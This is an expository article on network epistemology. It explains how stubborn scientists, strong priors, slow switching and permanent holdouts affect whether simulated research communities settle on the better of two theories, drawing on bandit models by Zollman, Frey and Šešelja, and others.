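# Stubborn scientists and the survival of rival theories: strong priors, holdouts and slow updating in well-connected communities

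## How a scientific community can drop the better theory too early

Stubbornness in science is the habit of staying with a theory after the evidence has moved most colleagues to a rival. Although this is a fault by ordinary standards of good reasoning, some philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s that a research community needs some of it, because a theory that everyone abandons early is never fully tested. From 2007 onwards, simulations of groups of scientists who learn from one another made this argument more precise. These simulations belong to network epistemology, the study of how a group's pattern of communication affects what its members come to believe.

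In the simplest version of the problem, doctors choose between two treatments, A and B, for the same disease. Each cures a fixed share of patients, but nobody knows either share. A doctor who gives a patient B learns something about B and nothing about A. If every doctor prefers B, they get no evidence about A, even though A may be the better treatment. Something like this happened with peptic ulcers. Doctors blamed stomach acid for decades, and hardly anyone tested the bacterial explanation that turned out to be right.

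Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown rates of winning and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. Choosing between theories is a similar problem if a theory is treated as a way of working that succeeds at some rate when scientists apply it. The comparison is imperfect because real theories can run out of fruitful applications or open up new ones, whereas the machines in these models always pay out at the same rate.

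A gambler with many plays ahead should sometimes try the slot machine that looks worse, in case the early results were misleading. In most of the models, scientists don't do this. They are myopic, meaning that they always work on the theory that currently looks best and never run trials just to learn. One reason for this assumption is that grants and tenure reward current success. Another, which Zollman explains in the survey *Beliefs and Social Networks*, is that exploration is a public good. A scientist who tests the unpromising theory bears the burden but shares the benefit with everyone who reads the results, so each scientist has a reason to leave the testing to others.

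### What a single learner can miss

To simulate such a scientist, one needs a way to represent what she believes about a treatment and how results change it. The models use the beta distribution, a probability distribution over all possible success rates between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, which work as a tally of successes and failures. Her best estimate of the success rate is the mean of the distribution:

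α / (α + β)

If she then sees *n* new trials with *s* successes, she adds the successes to α and the failures to β, and the mean becomes

(α + s) / (α + β + n)

Her starting tally represents her opinion before she has seen any data. The larger it is, the less a given batch of results changes that opinion. With enough trials, the starting tally stops mattering and the mean approaches the true rate, but only for a treatment she uses.

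Kevin Zollman, the philosopher who brought these models into the study of science, used an example to show what can go wrong. A scientist expects treatment A to work with probability 0.25 and treatment B with probability 0.75. (Tallies of 1 success and 3 failures for A, and 3 successes and 1 failure for B, would give those expectations.) The true rates are 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B. Because she is myopic, she uses B. Suppose that 75 of her first 100 patients recover. Her tally for B is now 78 successes and 26 failures, and its mean is still exactly 0.75. Her tally for A is still 1 and 3 because she has not used it.

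She has made no mistake in updating, and her belief about B is correct, but she will almost certainly never try A. Only a run of failures with B could make her switch. Nine in a row at the start would be enough, because they would lower her estimate of B's success rate to 3/13, or about 0.23. With a true success rate of 0.75, that happens roughly once in 260,000 attempts.

A learner who overrates an option keeps using it and discovers her mistake, but one who underrates an option avoids it, so she gets no evidence that could change her mind. This asymmetry is called the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias against underrated options persists even when the learner only tries them less often, rather than avoiding them completely.

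### What sharing results does to a group

A colleague who started out in favour of A could correct her by producing results that show everyone how good it is. Whether this happens depends on who sees whose results. Zollman compared three networks. In the complete network, everyone sees all results. In the cycle, the scientists form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel is a cycle with one extra member linked to all the others.

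In Zollman's simulations every scientist began with random tallies between 0 and 4. In each round she applied her preferred method 1,000 times, then updated on her own results and those of her neighbours. The true success rates were 0.500 and 0.499, so close that if one scientist tried each method 1,000 times, the better one would come out ahead only about 51 per cent of the time. After 10,000 rounds Zollman checked whether every member of the group had settled on the better method. This happened most often in the cycle, less often in the wheel and least often in the complete network. He also simulated every possible network of up to six scientists, and on average the denser ones were less reliable.

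In an invented example, method A succeeds at a rate of 0.500 and method B at 0.499. Three of seven scientists start with A and four with B. B performs at its true rate, but the three users of A are unlucky and record 475, 485 and 510 successes in 1,000 trials each, or 1,470 out of 3,000, a rate of 0.490. A shortfall at least that large happens about one time in seven.

In the complete network, all seven scientists add the same results to their tallies. Their starting opinions counted for at most eight trials each, so the new data far outweigh them, and all seven now estimate A at about 0.490 and B at about 0.499. They all choose B, and their estimate for A stops changing because nobody is testing A. The group would return to A only if a long run of bad luck brought B's average below 0.490, and each further round makes this less likely by adding 7,000 trials of B.

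Suppose that on the cycle, the three users of A are separated by users of B. The scientist who recorded 510 successes sees no other trials of A, so she estimates its success rate at about 0.510 and keeps using it. A neighbour who hears about A only from her will switch to it. A therefore gets at least 2,000 more trials in the next round, despite the disappointing results elsewhere in the ring. Her estimate is too high, but more testing will correct it, whereas the complete network's estimate stays too low because nobody there is still testing A.

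In such models, sparsely connected communities reach the correct consensus more often than densely connected ones, though more slowly. This is the Zollman effect. Sparse connections help by prolonging what Zollman called transient diversity, a period in which the community tests rival theories for long enough to judge them before converging. A group that drops the better theory in the first round has too little diversity, but a group still split after 10,000 rounds has also failed, because some of its members are still using the worse method.

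The same failure can occur without beta distributions or Zollman's particular numbers. In *Bandit Social Learning under Myopic Behavior*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues studied agents who resemble customers reading reviews on an online platform. They derived severe failures of exploration for a wide range of myopic rules, requiring only that the agents' behaviour be consistent with confidence intervals around each option's expected reward. But myopia does no harm where self-interest already leads people to try everything. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives a simple case in which each agent chooses twice between two options with fixed payoffs and keeps the larger reward. The first agent tries both, so everybody after her knows which is better.

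Sparse communication helps only in some cases. Zollman notes in his survey that diversity has little value when one option is plainly better, because individuals will find it on their own. The experimental support is also indirect. Several experimenters have placed people in networks and found that limiting information sometimes improves the group's performance, but their subjects were mostly searching for the best of many related solutions rather than choosing between two slot machines.

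### Philosophers on the uses of dogmatism

Limiting what scientists know about each other's work is an unattractive way to preserve a rival theory. An older tradition relied instead on scientists' stubbornness. Karl Popper is a surprising member of that tradition, since his philosophy demanded that scientists try to refute their theories. Yet he wrote in 1975 that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress". He thought that none of the competing theories could show its strength unless the defenders of the old ones resisted seriously.

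Parusnikova's *Popperův flirt s dogmatismem* ("Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism") collects similar passages from several of Popper's books, including a warning that an undefended theory might be abandoned before it has contributed anything. Popper also approved of how astronomers reacted when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, postulated an unknown planet, and found Neptune. Parusnikova objects that Popper has no criterion for how much dogmatism is right, and so no way to settle how long a theory deserves protection or when it has shown its strength. Without a criterion, she argues, the demand for criticism is no longer binding, and any defender of a failing theory can claim to need more time. The philosopher W. W. Bartley thought the word "dogmatism" unnecessary here. According to the blog post *Persisting with a refuted theory* (2014), he held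 that scientists can admit a theory is in trouble and keep working on it in case somebody resolves the difficulty.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued in 1977 that if all scientists shared one algorithm for choosing between theories, they would all make the same choice at the same time. No new theory would then go through a period when some researchers work within it while others work within its traditional rival. He concluded that science needs "a decision process which permits rational men to disagree". Popper criticized the researchers of Kuhn's "normal science", who work inside an accepted framework without questioning it, as victims of indoctrination. But his view on the need for some resistance to early evidence was closer to Kuhn's than this suggests.

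Kuhn's problem appears in the complete network, where the opinions of seven scientists with the same data and the same rule move together. His solution was to let scientists differ in their standards, but the simulations show that they don't need to. Zollman's scientists all update in the same way, and different starting opinions are enough, provided that something stops the first results from erasing those differences.

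Paul Feyerabend defended tenacity, the practice of sticking with a theory through its difficulties, partly because "it takes time to build a good theory". He also rejected what he called the relative autonomy of facts, the assumption that the facts bearing on a theory are available whatever other theories scientists are pursuing. Bandit problems violate this assumption by construction, since the facts about A exist only if somebody works on A. Feyerabend went further than the modellers by denying that the plurality of theories was a preliminary stage that would end with a single true one. In the models, a plurality that never ends counts as a failure.

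Parusnikova's question about how much stubbornness to allow is still a good one, and none of these philosophers answered it. A model can at least represent the amount as a number, the size of the starting tally. When Zollman made the tallies large enough, the complete network became the most reliable of his three networks.

### The independence thesis

If a group does better because its members resist evidence, good advice for a scientist may differ from good advice for a scientific community. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) proved theorems supporting this idea in *The Independence Thesis*. The thesis is that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. They counted a method as rational if its chance of choosing a best available option approaches one as inquiry continues. The myopic rule fails this test for a scientist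 working alone, as the example with 0.25 and 0.75 suggests.

Scientists who would each be reliable alone can form an unreliable group. Suppose a scientist tries a random theory at step *n* with probability of about 1/*n* and otherwise uses the one with the best record. Alone, she is reliable because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she never stops experimenting altogether. Now suppose she experiments less when she has more colleagues to learn from, which seems sensible because she has more evidence. If she sees the results of *k* scientists, including herself, she tries a random theory with probability 1/*n*ᵏ. For *k* = 3, these probabilities add up to only about 1.2, so she makes hardly any random trials after the first. If all her colleagues do the same, the whole group can get stuck on the worse theory.

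Conversely, stubborn scientists who may fail alone can succeed as a community. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues imagine scientists who each have a favourite theory. At step *n*, each scientist works on her favourite with probability 1/*n*, whatever its record, and otherwise on the theory with the best results so far. Alone, she may fail because she only tries her favourite and the current leader. But if every theory has at least one such champion in a connected network, the best theory keeps getting tested. Its champion's neighbours learn how good it is, then their neighbours do, and eventually the whole community adopts it.

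This result supports Popper's claim, but the stubbornness involved is mild. By step 100, a champion sets the evidence aside only about one time in a hundred, so she is far less stubborn than a holdout who refuses to change her mind. The theorem also requires every theory to have a champion, and it guarantees success only in the limit, with no bound on how long the community may have to wait.

Whether the independence thesis holds also depends on how strict the test is. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues considered a stricter test, which a method passes only if it succeeds in every network, whatever methods the other members use. Individuals who all pass this test always form a successful group, so half of the thesis fails. The other half still holds, because the champions succeed as a group even when surrounded by outsiders with worse methods, although no champion would pass the test on her own.

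Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that irrational members could in principle make a group rational. But they doubt that this explains much about real groups, because it would be a strange coincidence if people's errors regularly served the common good. Their example is the information cascade, in which people act in turn and see only what others did, so later arrivals copy the early ones and ignore their own evidence. Some people refuse to copy, which gives those after them something to learn from. Rich and Liu compare this refusal to cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by being selfish but both do worse if both are selfish. Biologists and economists looked for reasons that make cooperation worthwhile instead of just calling cooperators irrational, and Rich and Liu want the same for people who stick to their own evidence.

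Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens have argued that the pursuit of credit can spread researchers across rival programmes. A scientist who stays with an unpopular theory has few competitors for the credit if it succeeds, so a choice that looks stubborn to her colleagues may be a reasonable bet.

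## Simulations of scientists with strong prior beliefs

The prospect of credit can keep a scientist working on an unpopular theory even if she expects it to fail. A scientist firmly convinced of the theory doesn't need that incentive, because a few bad results barely change her mind. In 2010 Zollman tested whether such conviction could keep a theory from being abandoned in a community where everyone sees all the results. He kept the myopic scientists and their updating rule, and enlarged only the tallies of successes and failures they start with.

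Statisticians call such a starting belief a prior. A prior is strong, or extreme, if it counts for as much as a large body of past data. This is separate from how favourable it is. Tallies of 4 successes and 4 failures, 10 and 10, or 40 and 40 all express the opinion that a method works half of the time. Suppose that three scientists start with these tallies and then all see the method succeed in 8 of 12 trials, a rate of about 0.67. The updating formula gives them different estimates:

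| Starting tally (successes / failures) | Weight of the 12 new trials in the estimate | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 / 4 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 10 / 10 | 38% | 0.56 |
| 40 / 40 | 13% | 0.52 |

*Communication and Diversity* (2014), a set of lecture slides on Zollman's model, describes an agent with larger tallies as more dogmatic. The scientist who starts with 40 and 40 still counts every new success and failure at full value, exactly as the others do, so she is not dogmatic in the sense of refusing to listen. Her only possible fault is her starting tally, which stands for 80 trials that nobody ran. A real scientist's strong prior might sum up years of experience, and then it would be hard to call it a fault. In his survey, Zollman lists strong initial opinions among the ways to keep a community diverse, and he puts the word "unreasonably" in quotation marks when describing them.

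### What happened when Zollman strengthened the priors

Zollman reused the set-up in which the cycle had outperformed the complete network, with seven scientists, success rates of 0.500 and 0.499, and 10,000 rounds of 1,000 trials per scientist. He changed only the range from which he drew every α and β, raising its upper limit from 4 to, eventually, several thousand. He repeated the simulations on the cycle, the wheel and the complete network.

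Raising the limit gives the starting opinions more weight but does not make them more varied. A scientist's estimate depends on the ratio of α to β, and the ratios are spread in the same way whether the limit is 4 or 7,000. In both cases, about a third of the starting estimates lie below 0.25 or above 0.75, although the true rates differ by only 0.001. The average tally carries the weight of 4 trials when the limit is 4, and of 7,000 trials when the limit is 7,000. At the higher limit, only about one tally in a hundred carries less weight than the 1,000 trials that a scientist runs in a single round.

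At a limit of 1,000, little had changed: the cycle was still the most reliable network and the complete network the least. At around 3,000, the three networks performed almost equally well. At very high limits, the order had reversed, and the complete network was by far the best. Its performance had improved, while that of the cycle and the wheel had got worse.

These thresholds make sense given how much data the scientists produce. On the complete network, everyone sees 7,000 new trials in the first round, usually split between the two methods. That easily outweighs an average prior worth 1,000 trials. But if the average prior is worth 7,000, most scientists who begin with a clear preference will still have it when the second round starts.

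At the crossing point near 3,000, communities were slightly less reliable than with the best combinations, which were weak priors on the cycle and very strong priors on the complete network. But their reliability hardly depended on who was connected to whom. Zollman called this a low-risk position, which seems right for a community that cannot choose or does not know its pattern of communication.

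He also measured the variance in the scientists' choices in each round, which is zero when all seven use the same method and highest when they split four to three. With weak priors, the complete network lost its variety so quickly that its curve is almost invisible on his graph. When α and β could be as high as 7,000, all three networks stayed divided for much longer. The complete network then began to converge as results accumulated. He had named this pattern transient diversity, and here it arose even though the scientists shared all their results.

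In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared the strength of priors with changes to network density, community size, how agents learn, and the number of weak ties. They concluded that reducing connections is only one way to make a community more accurate, and that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources.

### Why strong priors suit a dense network

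In the earlier invented example, the complete network abandoned A, the better method, after its three users recorded only 1,470 successes in 3,000 trials. Suppose instead that those three scientists have strong priors, each starting with 2,000 successes and 1,500 failures for A (an estimate of 0.571) and 1,750 of each for B (0.500). After the same unlucky round, their tally for A is 3,470 successes in 6,500 trials, or 0.534. B has performed at its true rate of 0.499 in 4,000 trials, so their estimate for B is just under 0.500. All three therefore keep using A, and everyone in the network sees the results of their next 3,000 trials.

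Their estimate of A is still much too high, and it will take a long time to come down. How long depends on the surplus in the prior, meaning the number of successes beyond what the true rate would have produced. As a second illustration, take a scientist whose prior for some theory is 6,000 successes and 4,000 failures, when the theory's true rate is 0.5. In 10,000 trials that rate would give 5,000 successes, so her surplus is 1,000. New trials at the true rate do not remove this surplus. They only dilute it in a growing total. For her estimate to fall from 0.600 to 0.501, the surplus has to shrink to a thousandth of the whole tally:

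(6,000 + 0.5*n*) / (10,000 + *n*) = 0.501, which gives *n* = 990,000

She needs about 990,000 new trials to get rid of an opinion that was worth only 10,000. How many rounds this takes depends on how many people's results she sees:

| Whose results she sees | Trials per round | Rounds needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only her own | 1,000 | 990 |
| Her own and two neighbours' (cycle) | 3,000 | 330 |
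| All seven scientists' (complete network) | 7,000 | 142 |

The table assumes that everyone she sees is testing this theory and that the results match the true rate exactly. If some of them are testing the rival, it takes longer.

A delay of 990,000 trials is less extreme than it sounds, because the problem is very hard. When two methods succeed at rates of 0.500 and 0.499, it takes about two million trials of each before the gap is twice its standard error, the usual measure of how much such a difference is likely to vary by chance. A community with weak priors on the complete network may settle on a method after 7,000 trials in total. Those trials provide almost no evidence about which method is better, so the choice depends mostly on luck. Strong priors keep the scientists from settling until they have much more data.

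Dense communication therefore helps scientists with strong priors give up mistaken opinions sooner, because data reach them faster. A single misleading result changes few of their minds, and the main danger is that they will hold on to mistaken opinions too long. When priors were weak, dense communication spread a misleading result to everyone before anyone could check it.

### Why strong priors fail on a sparse network

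On the cycle, the scientist in the table needs 330 rounds to correct her inflated opinion, compared with 142 on the complete network. The simulation runs for 10,000 rounds, so most cycles would finish in time if scientists only had to correct their opinions of theories they were testing themselves.

The longer delays come from theories that scientists underrate, because they depend on their neighbours for evidence about them. In an extreme case, where every batch of results again matches the true rate, six of the seven scientists have tallies of 1,000 successes and 6,000 failures for A, and 6,000 successes and 1,000 failures for B. The seventh has the opposite tallies and is the only one to use A.

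On the complete network, the six users of B all see the seventh scientist's results from the first round onward. Their estimates of A rise towards 0.500 while their estimates of B fall towards 0.499. The two estimates cross after about 2,900 rounds, and all six switch to A together.

On the cycle, only the two scientists next to her see any trials of A. They switch after about 3,750 rounds. Until then, the next two around the ring have seen only trials of B, and their estimate of A is still 1/7. They switch roughly 2,900 rounds later. Only then do the last two begin to learn about A, and they take almost 2,800 more rounds. The whole ring has adopted A after about 9,400 rounds, just before the cutoff. If everyone's starting tallies were 10 per cent larger, these times would be 10 per cent longer, and the cycle would still be divided when Zollman stopped the simulation, whereas the complete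 network would have finished after about 3,200 rounds.

Six scientists would rarely draw priors this lopsided and this similar, and in real runs of the simulation some batches are lucky and others unlucky. But the example shows how strong priors and sparse links worsen each other's effects. Each scientist takes thousands of rounds to persuade, and on the cycle most of them cannot begin to learn about A until a neighbor has been persuaded.

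Zollman found that the cycle and the wheel lost reliability because more of those communities failed to agree on any method within 10,000 rounds. He counted this as a failure because he considered 10,000 rounds of experiments an extreme length of time already. That is a fair way to judge a research community, which cannot wait forever, but it means that his ranking at high limits measures speed as well as accuracy. A cycle that needed 10,400 rounds to reach the right answer would count as a failure, just like one that settled on the wrong answer.

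His description of the combined case is too strong for the same reason. He wrote that scientists with both extreme beliefs and little information never abandon their initial diversity, but in his model they eventually must. If a connected network stayed divided, some user of B would have a neighbor who uses A. She would see unlimited results for both methods, which would eventually outweigh any finite prior, so she would learn that A is better and switch. The simulations show only that this can take longer than 10,000 rounds.

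Zollman applied the result to peptic ulcers. In 1954 a widely read study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the bacterial explanation. Zollman suggested that more steadfast supporters might have run their own studies, but that if researchers had been both dogmatic and poorly informed, they might still be arguing about it today. This is speculative, but it matches the two failures in the model, where a community either drops a good theory too early or takes too long to adopt it.

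### What the result requires

Other philosophers soon repeated the finding in more general terms. Douven and Kelp wrote in 2011 that a certain dogmatism may benefit a community, and Muldoon wrote in 2013 that stubborn scientists can help consensus to track the truth. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor quote both remarks in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They regard models like Zollman's as "how-potentially" stories, which identify something that might happen in a real community and is worth looking for there. In their own simulations, sparse networks had an advantage only when the problem was hard, and Zollman's test of strong priors used a very hard problem.

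His result also depends on how he drew the priors. He drew each scientist's prior independently, and she was as likely to start out favouring A as B. All seven scientists will therefore start out favouring the worse method in only about one community in 128. Almost every community begins with at least one scientist on each side, and strong priors help to keep both sides at work. *Communication and Diversity* states explicitly that each hypothesis must have some dogmatic scientists defending it.

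Real scientists may have had the same teachers and read the same textbooks, so their opinions are not independent draws. Suppose that all seven learned as students that A was hopeless, and start with priors equivalent to 4,000 successes and 6,000 failures for A and the reverse for B. They all use B, and their estimate of it falls to about 0.499. That is still well above 0.4, so none of them ever tries A. Strong priors also make this community's mistake harder to correct. If a newcomer ran 1,000 trials of A and got 500 successes, a group with weak priors would immediately raise its estimate of A to about 0.5, but these seven would raise theirs only from 0.400 to 0.409.

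To judge whether a field is protected in the way that Zollman's simulated communities were, we would need to know which theories its stubborn scientists favor, as well as how many of them there are. If most researchers are strongly committed to the same theory, the field has plenty of dogmatism but very little of the diversity that made dogmatism useful in the simulations.

The priors must also be weak enough for the available data to overturn them. In 10,000 rounds, seven scientists run 70 million trials. Overturning a prior of 6,000 successes and 4,000 failures takes 990,000 trials. Overturning one a thousand times stronger, with 6 million successes and 4 million failures, would take 990 million, so even the complete network would still be divided at the cutoff. In Zollman's best communities, the priors were strong compared with the results of one round but weak compared with everything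 the community would eventually learn, because he ran the simulation for so long. In a field that produces a few small studies a year, much weaker priors could keep a mistaken theory going for a scientist's whole career.

A scientist who goes on believing in a theory after all her colleagues have given it up can be useful. In the complete network discussed earlier, A, the better method, has a disappointing record of 1,470 successes in 3,000 trials. Suppose that six of the scientists have weak priors and switch to B, while the seventh has a strong prior in favour of A and keeps using it. Her colleagues see her results. If she gets 500 successes in every 1,000 trials, A's overall record climbs back to 0.499 after about 27 more rounds, and the other six return to A. Luck could make this happen much sooner or much later, but without her it would probably never happen.

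If her strong prior had favoured B, she would have rescued nothing, because everyone was moving to B anyway. If the community had then correctly settled on A, she would have kept using B, the worse method, for a long time and added nothing to what her colleagues knew about A. A stubborn scientist protects a community only against losing the theory she favours. When nobody knows in advance which theory will need protecting, the community needs stubborn people on both sides. The champions in the theorem by Mayo-Wilson and colleagues had to meet the same condition.

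Zollman's experiment provides even less evidence about whether she is right. He assigned the priors at random, so a scientist's confidence carried no information about which method was better, and half of the confident scientists were confident about the wrong one. Any advice drawn from the model would be the same for a defender of A and a defender of B. He also didn't compare one stubborn scientist with a group of open-minded colleagues. He drew all seven scientists' priors from the same range and measured how often such communities succeeded as a whole.

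According to *Communication and Diversity*, the conflict between what is good for the scientist and what is good for the group may arise partly because the two are judged by different standards. In the model, a scientist succeeds if she picks the method with the highest expected payoff given her own beliefs, while the group succeeds if everyone ends up with the method that is in fact the best. A scientist can meet the first standard for thousands of rounds while holding a badly mistaken belief. Her colleagues may learn a great deal from the trials she runs because of that belief, but this does not make it any better supported.

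## Simulations of scientists who switch slowly or never

Zollman's scientists leave a theory as soon as they rate its rival higher, however strong their priors. Other modellers have made agents stubborn in choosing which theory to work on. These agents may keep working on their own theory, for a while or for good, even when they rate the rival higher.

Such agents differ in what would make them leave and in whether their colleagues can rely on their results:

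| Agent | When she leaves her theory | What she reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed switcher | After the rival has looked better for a set number of rounds | Her true results |
| Margin switcher | Once the rival looks better by a set amount | Her true results |
| Holdout | Never | Her true results |
| Biased agent | Never | Results skewed in favour of her theory |

These four affect a community very differently over thousands of rounds, but a colleague might not be able to tell them apart in any single round, since each is working on a theory that most people have given up.

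### Waiting before switching

Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, rebuilt Zollman's model without several of its simplifications, including the assumption that scientists change projects whenever a rival looks slightly better. In a companion paper, *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, they argue that some reluctance to switch is rational. If a scientist knows that the evidence so far is inconclusive, it makes sense for her to find out whether her theory's problems can be solved before she drops it. Switching also takes time and money, because she may need new equipment and skills.

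They called this reluctance rational inertia. In their model, a scientist switches theories only after the rival has looked better to her for ten rounds. She updates her beliefs as Zollman's scientists do, so for those ten rounds she works on a theory that she rates lower than the rival.

Frey and Šešelja also let the success rates change. The better theory starts at 0.500 and the worse at 0.499, as before, but every 100 rounds the better one moves a thousandth of the remaining distance towards 1, and the worse one moves a thousandth of the way towards 0. After 1,000 rounds the rates are about 0.505 and 0.494. A community that has settled on the worse theory will therefore see its results deteriorate and eventually return to the better one. Since every community ends up on the better theory, they measured how long it took until everyone was working on it for good.

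In the earlier example of seven scientists on the complete network, the three users of A left at once when A's record was 0.490 and B's was 0.499. With inertia, they would leave only if B kept its lead for ten rounds, and they would then be deciding on 30,000 trials of A instead of 3,000. Bad luck alone lowers A's record to 0.490 in about one case in seven after 3,000 trials, but in fewer than one in 3,500 after 30,000.

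Ten rounds are still far too few to tell 0.500 from 0.499 reliably, but waiting does far less harm than leaving too early. If all seven had moved to B after the first round, under Frey and Šešelja's changing rates, they would have stayed there for roughly 3,700 rounds before B's average fell below 0.490 and they returned to A.

Frey and Šešelja ran each setting 10,000 times, with communities of 4 to 11 scientists and up to 100,000 rounds. Without inertia, the cycle reached lasting agreement on the better theory sooner than the complete network, as Zollman had found. With inertia, the cycle lost this advantage. Slow switching also made communities faster overall, because fewer of them had to recover from a mistake. In Frey and Šešelja's slides on the model, the chart of average times to agreement has a scale up to 4,000 rounds without inertia and only 2,000 with it.

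Even when scientists had inertia, the cycle kept one advantage over the complete network, since its communities usually spent fewer rounds agreeing on the worse theory. But Frey and Šešelja noted that changing the network could make less difference than making the scientists more cautious.

Frey and Šešelja then asked whether too much sharing could explain why doctors dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers. Researchers had pursued both theories for at least half a century before the 1950s, then agreed on acid for about 30 years. Frey and Šešelja therefore looked for runs in which agreement on the worse theory lasted less than a third of the inquiry. They found 21,705 among 309,932 runs on the cycle, or 7 per cent, but only 1,802 among 310,010 on the complete network, or 0.6 per cent. They concluded that wide sharing was probably not the cause, and suspected a lack of criticism or of caution.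 The filter is loose, since it also lets through runs in which the mistaken agreement was very brief. But the results do show that a fully connected community of the kind Zollman described would seldom have kept both theories going for as long as the ulcer researchers did.

### Requiring a clear margin

Frey and Šešelja also tried a rule under which the rival counts as better only if its estimated success rate is at least 0.1 higher. In the example, B leads A by 0.009, so nobody switches. Communities with this rule never agreed on the worse theory.

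They were slower as a result. When scientists have neither inertia nor critical exchanges, the scale of the chart for this rule runs to 30,000 rounds. This delay is unsurprising, since the true rates in the model take about 10,400 rounds to drift 0.1 apart. The scientists' estimates lag even further behind because they average over all the earlier trials.

If the rates had stayed at 0.500 and 0.499, as in Zollman's version, the delay would never have ended. More data would bring both estimates closer to the true rates, which differ by only a hundredth of the required margin. A scientist who demands a margin is therefore a permanent holdout whenever the true difference is smaller than that margin. A scientist who only waits ten rounds will always leave a theory that keeps trailing.

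A margin can also help when there is no misleading evidence. Boroomand and Smaldino (2023), in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, simulated teams of 100 agents searching for the highest-scoring of about a million solutions, each a string of 20 zeros and ones. Modellers call the set of scored solutions a landscape. In simple problems each digit contributes to the score independently, so an agent can reach the best solution by changing one digit at a time and keeping each improvement. In complex problems each digit's contribution depends on ten others, so the agent tends to reach a local peak, a solution that no single change can improve, although much better ones exist.

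At each step an agent looks at her neighbours' solutions and copies the best one if it beats her own. Otherwise she experiments with her own solution. Boroomand and Smaldino made the agents reluctant to copy by giving each a threshold drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and they varied that maximum from 0 to 0.5. An agent copies a neighbour's solution only if it outscores her own by more than her threshold, on a scale where the best possible solution scores 1.

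A threshold of 0.5 is less extreme than it sounds, because the model raises raw scores to the eighth power before rescaling them. A solution whose raw score is 90 per cent of the maximum ends up with only 0.43, and an agent holding it would still copy the best solution, even with the highest threshold.

On complex problems, teams with higher thresholds found better solutions, but they took longer to agree and tried more changes on the way. On simple problems, every team found the best solution, so higher thresholds only added time and effort. The danger in this model is that the whole team will copy a decent solution early and climb the same local peak together. This can happen even though the agents see every score without error, a condition under which a bandit modeller would expect little trouble. Agents who decline to copy keep improving solutions that are worse for now, and some of these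 lead to higher peaks.

Boroomand and Smaldino call the reluctance superiority bias, after people's tendency to overrate themselves. They point out that it could equally be a sensible response to the burden of switching, and that the two explanations are indistinguishable in their model. The team benefits equally in either case.

Other models also link slow adoption to better results. In their review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino and colleagues (2024) describe a 1991 simulation by James March in which a firm and its employees hold beliefs about many features of the world and learn from each other. March's firms did better when employees adopted the firm's beliefs more slowly. Smaldino and colleagues argue that anything that prolongs transient diversity will improve a group's final solution, though the group will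 take longer to reach it. They make exceptions for problems that trial and error can solve and for groups whose members have conflicting goals.

Xu, Liu and He (2016), in *Individual Irrationality, Network Structure, and Collective Intelligence*, found that individual irrationality and network density influenced a group's performance more than anything else they varied. Moderate irrationality produced higher-quality knowledge and moderate agreement. Irrationality is broader than slow switching, so the result only loosely supports inertia, but it does suggest that the benefit has a limit.

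### What a permanent holdout does for her colleagues

A holdout is the extreme case of inertia, since she never switches theories, however large the other theory's lead or however long it lasts. Her effect on a complete network with honest sharing can be deduced from the rules of Zollman's model without simulation. The deduction below assumes *N* scientists, fixed success rates of 0.500 for A and 0.499 for B, and open-minded colleagues who always work on the theory with the higher estimate.

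If one scientist tests A, the better theory, in every round forever, the whole community eventually settles on A. Everyone's estimate of A approaches 0.500, and a colleague who kept choosing B would see her estimate of B approach 0.499. She can therefore choose B only a finite number of times before she works on A for good.

A permanent tester of B offers no such protection, because she produces no evidence about A if everyone else abandons it.

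A holdout can even do some damage. Suppose the others have settled on A after an unlucky start for B, which they dropped when its recorded rate was 0.490. If A's recorded rate then dipped temporarily to 0.495, they would stay with A. But if a holdout has meanwhile brought B's recorded rate back up to 0.499, the same dip makes them all switch to B. A's recorded rate then stays at 0.495 because no one is testing A.

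When each theory has one holdout, the holdout for A keeps testing A, as before, and all the open-minded scientists end up choosing A. The holdout for B keeps testing B, so from then on a fraction 1/*N* of all tests goes to the worse theory.

| Permanent holdouts | Where the open-minded scientists end up | Long-run share of tests on the worse theory | Does everyone end up on A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
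| None | A or B, depending on luck | None or all | Sometimes |
| One for A | A | None | Yes |
| One for B | A or B, depending on luck | 1/*N* or all | Never |
| One for each | A | 1/*N* | Never |

A community that doesn't know which theory is better is safest with one holdout for each. The holdout for the worse theory then wastes a share 1/*N* of the community's tests. Suppose that without holdouts the community would settle on the worse theory, B, with probability *q*. In the long run it would then waste an average share *q* of its tests, so it does better with the holdouts if *q* is greater than 1/*N*. That threshold is one in seven for seven scientists and one in a hundred for a hundred. If there are more than two theories and each has its own holdout, the wasted share rises by 1/*N* for each additional theory.

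Zollman's test of success, like Frey and Šešelja's, requires every scientist to settle on the better theory. If that theory is A, a community with 99 scientists on A and one on B fails, just like a community with all 100 on B. The requirement makes sense for testing whether a group reaches consensus, but it is a poor way to find out whether holdouts are useful, because a permanent holdout for the worse theory rules out success by definition. The share of scientists who use the better theory would be a fairer measure.

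The deduction also doesn't establish how soon the community will benefit. If a lone holdout tests A while her six colleagues test B, she needs about 1.2 million trials before the gap between the two theories is twice its standard error. At 1,000 trials per round, that takes about 1,200 rounds. With 99 colleagues it would still take about 1,000, because only she is testing A. The others may return to A much earlier by chance, and they would then produce evidence about it themselves.

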